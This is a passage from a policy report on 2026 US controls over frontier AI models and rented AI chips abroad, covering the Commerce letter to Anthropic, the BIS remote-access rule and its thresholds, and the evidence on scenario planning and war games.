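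One argument for the government is that foreign companies can capture some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this is probably not enough. It notes that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

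The government could also argue that some answers are themselves technology. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. However, it supports controlling only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted entire models, including their harmless uses.

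Lawyers disagree about how strong the government's case was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal authority plausible, but it was written before Bloomberg published the letter. Afterwards, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told *Fortune* that the government was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. Lutnick lifted the requirement a week later, so a court might decide there was nothing left to rule on, as the Supreme Court did in the Microsoft warrant case.

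### Review by other departments

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817, which they said must come before the government identifies an emerging technology.

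Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. An "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the departments that review license applications with BIS. He also said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. In S&P Global's (2026) account, he was comparing letters with licenses, which leaves open the members' question about section 4817. He could avoid that question if section 744.22 were enough by itself, but its wording about military intelligence in particular countries poorly fits a worldwide ban.

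Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, objected to what she saw as ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

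Other agencies were more involved in ending the restriction. The NSA, the White House science office and the national cyber director joined the technical talks, and a US official told Axios that agency heads gradually approved Anthropic's changes.

### Voluntary testing, the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order on testing advanced models. In it he expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes. He told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

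Officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). The White House kept the framework confidential, and on 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether submitting a model gave a company any assurance against a later letter. Cooperation had not protected Anthropic, which had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

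At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. OpenAI had already gone along with a government request, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. According to Crowell & Moring, the one-page text is voluntary and suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

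The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which sent the letter. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and jailbreaks, and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing powers. The October accounts of the Force include no findings, and its report is due in early February.

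| | Who has to act | What they have to do | Legal force for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing order, 2 June | Federal agencies | Design the classified test and the voluntary framework | None |
| Letter, 12 June | Anthropic | Get a license before any foreign person uses either model | Civil and criminal penalties, until withdrawn on 30 June |
| Accord, 29 September | Six companies, by their own promise | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | None |
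| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Four senior officials | Report within 120 days | None |

### Customers, allies and owners of compute

*Fortune* reported that the shutdown alarmed governments around the world. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. *Sovereign by necessity?* says that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access. It recommends that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on machines they control, and keep open-weight models in reserve, since nobody can switch off a copy the user already holds.

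Open-weight models are a limited backup, especially for cyber defense. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The best available substitute may also come from a country that the user's government distrusts.

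For owners of compute, the June letter is a warning that a tenant's main product can be taken offline within hours. A data-center operator would not be a party to the dispute and might learn of it only when the work stopped. It is unclear how much capacity stood idle in June, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and the company could have shifted work to them. An operator whose tenant runs a single model would be more exposed. If it rented out 10,000 chips by the hour at $3 each, it would lose about $13 million in rent during an 18-day shutdown. Under a fixed-term lease, the tenant would normally still owe the rent but would have to pay it without income from its model.

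Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the letter's reasoning, a company might also need licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure, even if they work in the United States. On a narrower reading, the government was concerned only with what these particular models could do in a cyberattack.

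## November 2026: licenses for remote access to AI chips

The June letter to Anthropic treated a foreigner's use of an American model as an export, although BIS had long advised that remote use of software was not one. BIS had given the same advice about rented chips, so under its published guidance a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia without anyone needing a license. On 19 November 2026 BIS closed most of this gap by requiring data centers outside the United States to get a license before renting large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese parents.

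### Why renting out chips was not an export

In January 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The customer sends in data and gets back results, while the chip stays in place.

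The advice mattered little until companies that could not buy the chips began renting them. From late 2023 exporters needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS did not say whether a Malaysian operator that bought chips to serve a Chinese tenant was buying them "for" the tenant, and many operators evidently assumed it was not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but operators could rent them out openly.

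### The Remote Access Security Act and the May guidance

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access to items that already need an export license, including access through cloud services. WilmerHale reports that BIS supported the bill. It has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

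In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older rules were still in force. The Diffusion Rule had moved the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. The confusion grew on 12 May 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress.

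BIS answered the companies on Sunday, 31 May, with guidance confirming that a license was still required for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company took delivery. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), the requirement had been in force since November 2023. The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS did not define the phrase. The guidance made clear that a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy H100s, but it did not settle whether the subsidiary could rent them from another company in Malaysia.

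### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data center if they know that it provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. The requirement applies in every foreign country, including Germany, Japan and Malaysia. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

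The threshold corresponds to a few hundred chips, according to National Law Review's calculations:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia Blackwell B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips tenants can use at once, and its wording sets no minimum period. An operator that rents out 1,000 H100s for a single day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents out 700 all year stays under it despite providing about 255 times as much computing.

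BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Suppose one tenant with a Chinese parent rents 600 H100s at an operator's first site and 300 at its second. With the H100's TPP rounded to 16,000:

- first site: 600 × 16,000 = 9.6 million
- second site: 300 × 16,000 = 4.8 million
- both sites: 14.4 million

Neither site crosses the threshold alone, but if they are linked, the operator exceeds it by 2.4 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. Two sites that take jobs from a common queue would probably count as linked, while sites that share only an owner and a billing department probably would not.

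On WilmerHale's reading, BIS applies the threshold to the combined access of all the covered companies an operator serves. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each at one site would therefore reach a combined total processing performance of 12.8 million. The tenants may not know about each other, so only the operator can track the total.

A tenant has no overall limit on the chips it rents. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 without any operator crossing the threshold. Those chips would be poorly suited to training one large model, which requires constant data exchange between chips, but they would work well for running finished models.

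### "To or for" a Chinese company

The rule covers computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a covered company, so using a middleman does not avoid it. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains that a customer with no Chinese owner is still covered if it trains models for a company from a D:5 country, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. A Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a Shanghai bank is therefore covered. Read literally, the last condition could also cover any developer with one paying customer in China, whatever it uses most of its chips for. BIS may not have meant to go that far, and public comments could prompt it to say so.

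A chip seller must obtain the data center's know-your-customer checks, and be able to give them to BIS, to show that it lacked "knowledge" of a forbidden use. The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control of the data center's customers, which BIS says will stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. The Justice Department's data rule generally applies to owners with 50% or more, while Holland & Knight reads the BIS rule as covering control as well as ownership. A fund that owns 40% of a customer and appoints its managers could therefore matter under the BIS rule even though it would not under the data rule.

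If the data center cannot or will not supply the information, the seller is presumed to know that the sale would break the rules unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Operators who promise their customers confidentiality could now lose their supply of chips if they refuse to name tenants.

The only broad exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The data center must provide the computing power solely for such a system, the system may not generate new content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. If a Chinese shopping company used its rented chips for recommendations by day and to train a chatbot at night, the exception would not cover any of the chips. Recommenders are a large commercial use of AI chips, so the exception spares Chinese internet companies much disruption, but it also gives them a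 reason to describe their workloads as recommenders.

The rule appears to have an unintended result. Because it covers the weaker 3A090.b chips and license exceptions do not apply, a Malaysian operator may need a license to rent out chips that its tenant could have had delivered to Shanghai with 25 days' notice to BIS.

### Chips already in the racks

The rule still applies after a chip is sold. If an operator bought H100s for local customers and later rents 758 of them to Chinese-owned ones, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" that requires a license, even if the chips haven't moved. Whoever holds the chips must get the license, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Suppliers who ship without a license must warn the recipient of this requirement.

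Operators also cannot avoid the rule by putting American chips into a server made elsewhere. Foreign products with a small enough share of American content are normally outside US export rules, but BIS has removed that allowance for this use.

Operators who served Chinese customers above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". A pending application is not enough. Nvidia's H200 licenses for China took more than half a year, so an operator who applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

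### Five more countries, and the position of the UAE

The rule's other large change is that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add more countries. In each case officials will weigh how well the country's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates with BIS. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, a less favorable status in the US export system, or blacklisting of the companies involved.

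Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports to BIS every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further users, the product, its control number and TPP, the quantity and the date. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. The exemption does not cover renting out the chips, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive them without a license but needs one to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-owned customers.

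Law firms disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a sixth country. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) names only five, as does BIS's summary, while Holland & Knight list the UAE as subject to a new requirement with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS had already required licenses for the UAE since 2023, when the country was in Country Group D:4. In July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into a group of close partners. This would normally have ended the requirement, but BIS kept it for everyone except approved recipients.

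For the most powerful chips, BIS did this only in the introduction to the July rule, where it said it would keep enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement in the UAE, as Baker McKenzie explain. The November rule abolished that requirement. Holland & Knight describe how BIS wrote the UAE's obligation into the regulations, without which it would have lost its legal basis. A company shipping to the UAE is therefore in much the same position as in October, and the new burden falls on the five countries.

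The approved recipients are UAE government agencies, eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and the local firms G42 and Core42. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, and to stay on the list the two firms have to become American companies by then or apply again. Approval covers only chip deliveries. BIS stated in July that approval does not override end-use controls, so G42 would need a license to rent computing power to Chinese tenants above the threshold.

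| Operator and location | License to receive H100s | License to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-owned customers |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | No, if the supplier reports monthly | Yes |
| G42 in the UAE | No, until 6 April 2027 | Yes |
| Other private company in the UAE | Yes, unless approved | Yes |
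| American company in Virginia | No | No |

The rule does not cover remote access to chips in US data centers, such as those in Virginia, because those chips have never been exported and the regulations define a transfer as a change in end use or end user within a foreign country. BIS's unfinished know-your-customer proposal for US cloud companies would have covered customers who rent those chips.

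### Chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies could also get computing power by designing their own chips and having a foreign factory make them. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The November rule removes two ways to overcome this presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of the five newly controlled countries or in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. These designers generally need BIS's approval or authorization. A Chinese designer that sets up in Singapore can therefore no longer rely on a packager's assurance about its chip.

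The change also affects countries that BIS did not set out to restrict. Factories now need a license to send certain advanced chips anywhere if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify for authorization because of Israel's country group, so those without BIS's approval face immediate disruption.

The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it. It removes the country tiers, the low-volume exception, the approval scheme for data centers and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which gives it authority over an H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. Without the weights control, the government's main tool for restricting a finished model is again a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic.

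### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS has long required licenses for sales when the seller knows of a dangerous use, and requiring a license to ship chips to a data center that serves Chinese developers fits that pattern well. The change-of-use provision fits somewhat less well, but the regulations already treated a new use within a foreign country as a transfer.

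WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control computing capacity sold as a service. The firm notes that BIS advised for years that the service was outside its regulations, then asked Congress for a law on remote access, and then acted without one. A judge could conclude that BIS had thought it lacked the power. BIS can reply that agencies often support bills that would only remove doubt about powers they already have.

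The 90-day deadline is the hardest part to defend. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and has rented 30% of them to Chinese tenants since 2024 would export nothing on 17 February, and neither the user nor the use would have changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that its license would lift. But BIS could probably carry out its threat to cut off future chips with an "is informed" letter or a blacklisting, whether or not the deadline would hold up in court. An operator that plans to buy another generation of Nvidia hardware therefore has little to gain from a successful legal challenge.

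BIS also claims that much of this renting was already illegal. In the introduction to the rule, it says that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips for a data center where a Chinese-owned company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies in violation to report themselves. In the earlier example, if the first site had 1,000 H100s, the tenant's 600 would be 60% of the total, and the operator's supplier should have had a license for them regardless of the 12,000,000 threshold.

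Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable, and the record supports the firm. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out capacity was not an export, and it did not withdraw that advice in 2023. Its May 2026 guidance let genuine operators continue for the time being. BIS has the stronger argument when a Chinese company arranged the purchase and the operator was only a front, since those chips were "for" the Chinese company in any ordinary sense. Companies between these two cases must decide whether to report voluntarily, which is difficult because a report can reduce a penalty but also gives BIS the facts it needs for a legal theory that no court has tested.

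### Is the threshold too low?

The threshold is less than half of the Diffusion Rule's low-volume allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a site with 758 H100s needs only about 1 megawatt.

At peak speed, 758 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and more than four years to reach 10^26. In practice, both would take much longer. A tenant renting just under that many chips could train a respectable model but not a leading one. If BIS cared only about frontier training, it could have set the limit several times higher and spared many ordinary customers.

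But BIS also wants to limit the running of models, which the Diffusion Rule had largely left unrestricted. Developers can easily divide that work among many small sites, so a higher threshold would have let a Chinese company assemble much more computing power for it from separate operators. The low threshold makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The threshold will also get stricter without any amendment, because each generation of chips reaches it with fewer units. It is equivalent to 758 H100s but only 223 B300s.

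### Can anyone check?

A location check can show that a chip is still in the country it was licensed for. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least about 25 milliseconds to reply to a server there. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone extracts the key or relays the random number to another chip that has it.

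The Diffusion Rule would have accepted timing checks like this from approved operators. They would suit the new requirement for the five countries, where the concern is that chips will be moved to China. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged tracking functions, and would probably object to any such feature in chips that China imports.

Location checks don't show who is using the chips. A Malaysian data center renting all its chips to Chinese customers would pass every check, because the chips are where they should be. To monitor remote access, an inspector would need usage records showing which account held how many chips and when. BIS could compare these with suppliers' delivery reports. An operator with 2,000 H100s has to account for 32 million TPP at any moment, whether rented, idle or in use by its own staff, and a large gap would be grounds for an inspection.

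These records are good evidence of how much compute an account used but poor evidence of who used it. The operator writes them and has an interest in staying under the threshold. An account in the name of a new Singaporean company may belong to anyone. The records also do not show whether a job is for a recommender system or a chatbot, and software that classifies workloads may not help if the customer disguises the job. An inspector would probably learn most by checking who owns the few largest accounts, since the rule matters only for tenants using hundreds of chips at once.

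BIS has to do this checking in many countries while it handles the new license applications. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of the split inside the government. The same departments had just quarreled in public over Megaspeed. Much therefore depends on Nvidia and the server makers, who must now question their customers or risk penalties. They can do this well for a large operator that orders every year, but they have much less influence over one that buys second-hand servers and does not need their goodwill.

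### First responses

In November, before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Since BIS will judge applications partly on a country's own controls, these disclosures could help Malaysian companies get licenses. They would also help Malaysian officials notice a site that draws far more power than its declared chips could use.

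Singaporean companies now need a license for advanced chips they want to use in Singapore, while American competitors operating there do not. Several of the best-known smuggling cases went through Singapore, and the government can improve its companies' chances of getting licenses by showing BIS that it investigates diversion.

Chinese developers can still use American data centers, small foreign sites and whatever H200s Beijing lets in. If ChinaTalk is right that rented capacity abroad makes up about a fifth of China's supply, the rule puts more computing power at risk than H200 deliveries had brought to the mainland by early November. Beijing therefore has more reason to admit the chips in Hong Kong, or to give domestic chips to companies that lose their foreign contracts.

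The first industry objections have come from law firms that advise chipmakers and data centers. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds linked sites together. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force, and the deadline for existing operators falls only 29 days after comments close.

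## Scenario exercises: how they work and what they have shown

A Malaysian data-center operator with many Chinese tenants needs a license by 17 February 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold after reading public comments. The operator has to decide now whether to keep those tenants, look for others or leave some chips idle. Scenario planning is meant for decisions like this, because the people involved don't have to agree first on what will happen.

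### From RAND and Shell to the present method

American and French government agencies began using scenarios in the 1950s for policies whose effects would last for decades, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Herman Kahn, one of the pioneers, worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research organization with roots in the US Air Force. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so planners could not extrapolate from past cases.

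The oil company Shell took up the method in the late 1960s and coped better than its competitors when oil prices jumped in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenarios. Shell is still the standard success story, but it is weak evidence because business writers chose it for having done well. A company whose scenarios had missed the price rise would not have become famous for them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes UPS's 2001 purchase of Mail Boxes Etc., which had more than 3,500 shops. UPS managers had earlier worked with a scenario of a deregulated world market. The article calls such examples anecdotal.

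Practitioners differ on the details, but a typical exercise has six steps. Suppose a British health ministry wants to train and run AI models on patient records.

1. Fix the decision and its date. The ministry must choose by next summer between a ten-year contract with an American cloud company and a data center of its own.
2. List the driving forces, such as American license rules, chip prices, electricity costs, privacy law, the quality of open-weight models and patients' trust.
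3. Separate the predictable from the uncertain. The ministry can count on having more records and faster chips. It can't know whether Washington will again cut foreigners off from a model, or whether open-weight models will catch up with closed ones.
4. Build a few contrasting scenarios. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four scenarios, and the team drops any that contradict themselves.
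5. Test the options in each scenario. The American contract does badly if Washington restricts access, and worst if open-weight models also lag. The ministry's own data center costs more but keeps running. The comparison may suggest a third option, such as a three-year contract plus a small machine that can run an open-weight model.
6. Choose signposts, for example a new license requirement for foreign users, and decide in advance what to do when one appears.

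The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to treat whatever has been stable lately as predictable. In 2024 a chip exporter could reasonably have expected the US government to keep blocking sales to China of any chip as good as the H200.

The number of possible scenarios grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) started its first AI scenarios in 2023 with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

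### Stress tests, tabletop exercises and robust decision-making

In a stress test, a team looks for conditions under which an existing plan fails. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the updated British set, includes instructions for this and also recommends testing plans against three kinds of sudden shock: a policy that should work fails, a trend that should continue stops, or something happens that nobody expected. A stress test is quick when someone else has already written the scenarios, but because it starts from the plan, it may not suggest a better one.

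A tabletop exercise tests how people react to a crisis. Participants play assigned roles, usually for a few hours and without touching any real system. Borchers et al. (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, note that these exercises need far less equipment than technical drills on simulated networks, and that managers without technical skills can take part. Players may find out that nobody knows who has the authority to shut a system down, a problem a written scenario can easily miss. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop proceedings, proposes that rival states play such games together to learn about each other's intentions and emergency procedures. The weakness is that each run follows one path, and other players might have taken another.

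Robust decision-making, which RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, replaces the handful of scenarios with thousands of simulated futures. For the health ministry, an analyst would build a computer model with ranges for chip prices, electricity costs, and the date and length of any loss of access. The model would run each option through thousands of combinations and calculate its regret in each, which is how far it falls short of the best option for that future. The analyst would then look for an option whose regret is tolerable in most futures, and for the conditions that the remaining bad cases have in common. The analyst therefore identifies the important futures after testing the options, whereas a scenario team picks its futures beforehand. But the model can only vary the factors someone has put into it, so if nobody thought of a license requirement imposed suddenly by letter,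 none of the simulated futures will include one.

### What governments and research bodies have tried

*Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about a race to build very advanced AI, is one of the longest series of published AI exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team commits to two policy actions and a research budget without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator decides what happens. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, and participants included students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies.

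Compute affected the outcome of these games but did not decide it alone. Players tried to hoard compute, researchers and data. Military action before the endgame was mostly over Taiwan. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and they made conflict more likely. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, so a team that had spent more on compute than its rivals could still lose its lead.

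In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a one-day exercise called *AI National Security Scenarios* with Canadian officials, academics and business people. In July, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Europe, described five futures ranging from a plateau in AI progress to much faster change. The Centre says it used Shell's energy scenarios as a model because they show how supply bottlenecks can speed up or choke off a technology, as chip and power shortages could do to AI.

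RAND has run games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In its "Day After" games, participants act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one game. In the first turn, players learn that China has begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help.

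Players could not tell whether either claim was true, and much of their advice depended on it. Many recommended giving AI companies more capital, looser energy rules and access to government data, including classified data. Players who thought the first to get there would keep a lasting advantage wanted to act so fast that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. The runs led to agreement that officials needed better information about frontier AI and a framework for dealing with the companies that build it.

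*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs in which players put the most weight on preparing before the crisis, with fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier infrastructure and a written response plan. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third game, played in ten runs with 119 participants, which began with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. These three reports cover 20 runs, a small part of the series, which has hundreds of runs according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

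The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) has four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD says they informed the International AI Safety Report 2026. GO-Science published its five scenarios on 15 June 2026. They differ in the rate of technical progress and the degree of security, international cooperation and access to the best models. In one, Open Frontier, a conflict in East Asia disrupts chip supplies, and the compute shortage slows AI progress after 2028.

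In July, members and staff of two House committees played a war game run by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a Taiwan crisis in which China uses AI to attack transport networks that American forces would need, including railways and ports. The exercise focused on how American officials responded.

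It is hard to find a policy that came out of these exercises. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a report on the same war game, mentions two cybersecurity funding bills that would address weaknesses the game exposed, but one was introduced in June, the month before the House members played. The best-documented official use is in Britain, where the health department adapted three of GO-Science's scenarios to hospitals and social care and interviewed clinicians, regulators and companies about them. Among other things, it wanted to know whether Britain should build its own AI or buy it. GO-Science describes the procedure in detail but names no decision that changed as a result. The department left out both scenarios in which AI progress slows, so it could not learn from the exercise how its plans would fare if that happened.

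### Experiments on judgment

Researchers have rarely tested whether scenario work leads to better decisions. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on managers' judgment, all with students. Schoemaker (1993) found that MBA students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, but Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology students became more sure than a control group. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning made them less likely to change their choice when only the wording of a problem changed. By the students' own ratings, it also improved their decisions more than traditional planning tools did.

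Phadnis and colleagues studied working experts in three day-long workshops at American transportation agencies, which had real investments to rank for the next 30 years. The agencies invited executives, officials and others who knew the region. The researchers assigned them to scenarios at random, keeping a similar mix of organizations in each group. The experts judged the investments before they saw any scenario and again after the group had compared all of them.

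| | State transportation department | Ocean port | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experts judged | 16 investments | 15 investments | 4 strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure |
| Before-and-after pairs | 343 | 285 | 351 |
| Judgments that changed | 55% | 69% | Not reported |
| Main result | No significant change in confidence | Average confidence 81.1% before, 81.4% after | Least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% of choices |

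Working through scenarios changed people's judgments, but not all in the same direction. At the port, the researchers also measured the effect of a single scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgments about that investment became more favorable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. Experts who were certain at the start changed 37% of their judgments, about half the average rate. At the federal agency, support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%, although half the recommendations still favored the least flexible strategy.

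These results can't show that the scenarios caused the effect. The agencies needed everyone's opinion, so there was no control group, and a day of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. The 351 pairs came from only 27 people. One person's 13 answers are likely to resemble each other, but the statistical tests treat them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The questionnaire also identified which strategies were more flexible, which may have nudged people toward them. Above all, a preference for flexibility doesn't show that people decided well, and nobody can yet say which 30-year investments were right.

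*Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closer to measuring outcomes. Players in a laboratory business game could succeed only if they gave up a strategy that had stopped working, and those who analyzed several scenarios were more willing to switch. How much the analysis helped depended on how well they had been doing. But the game was designed to reward switching, whereas a company that reorganized its sites in early 2025 to suit the Diffusion Rule would have done better to wait.

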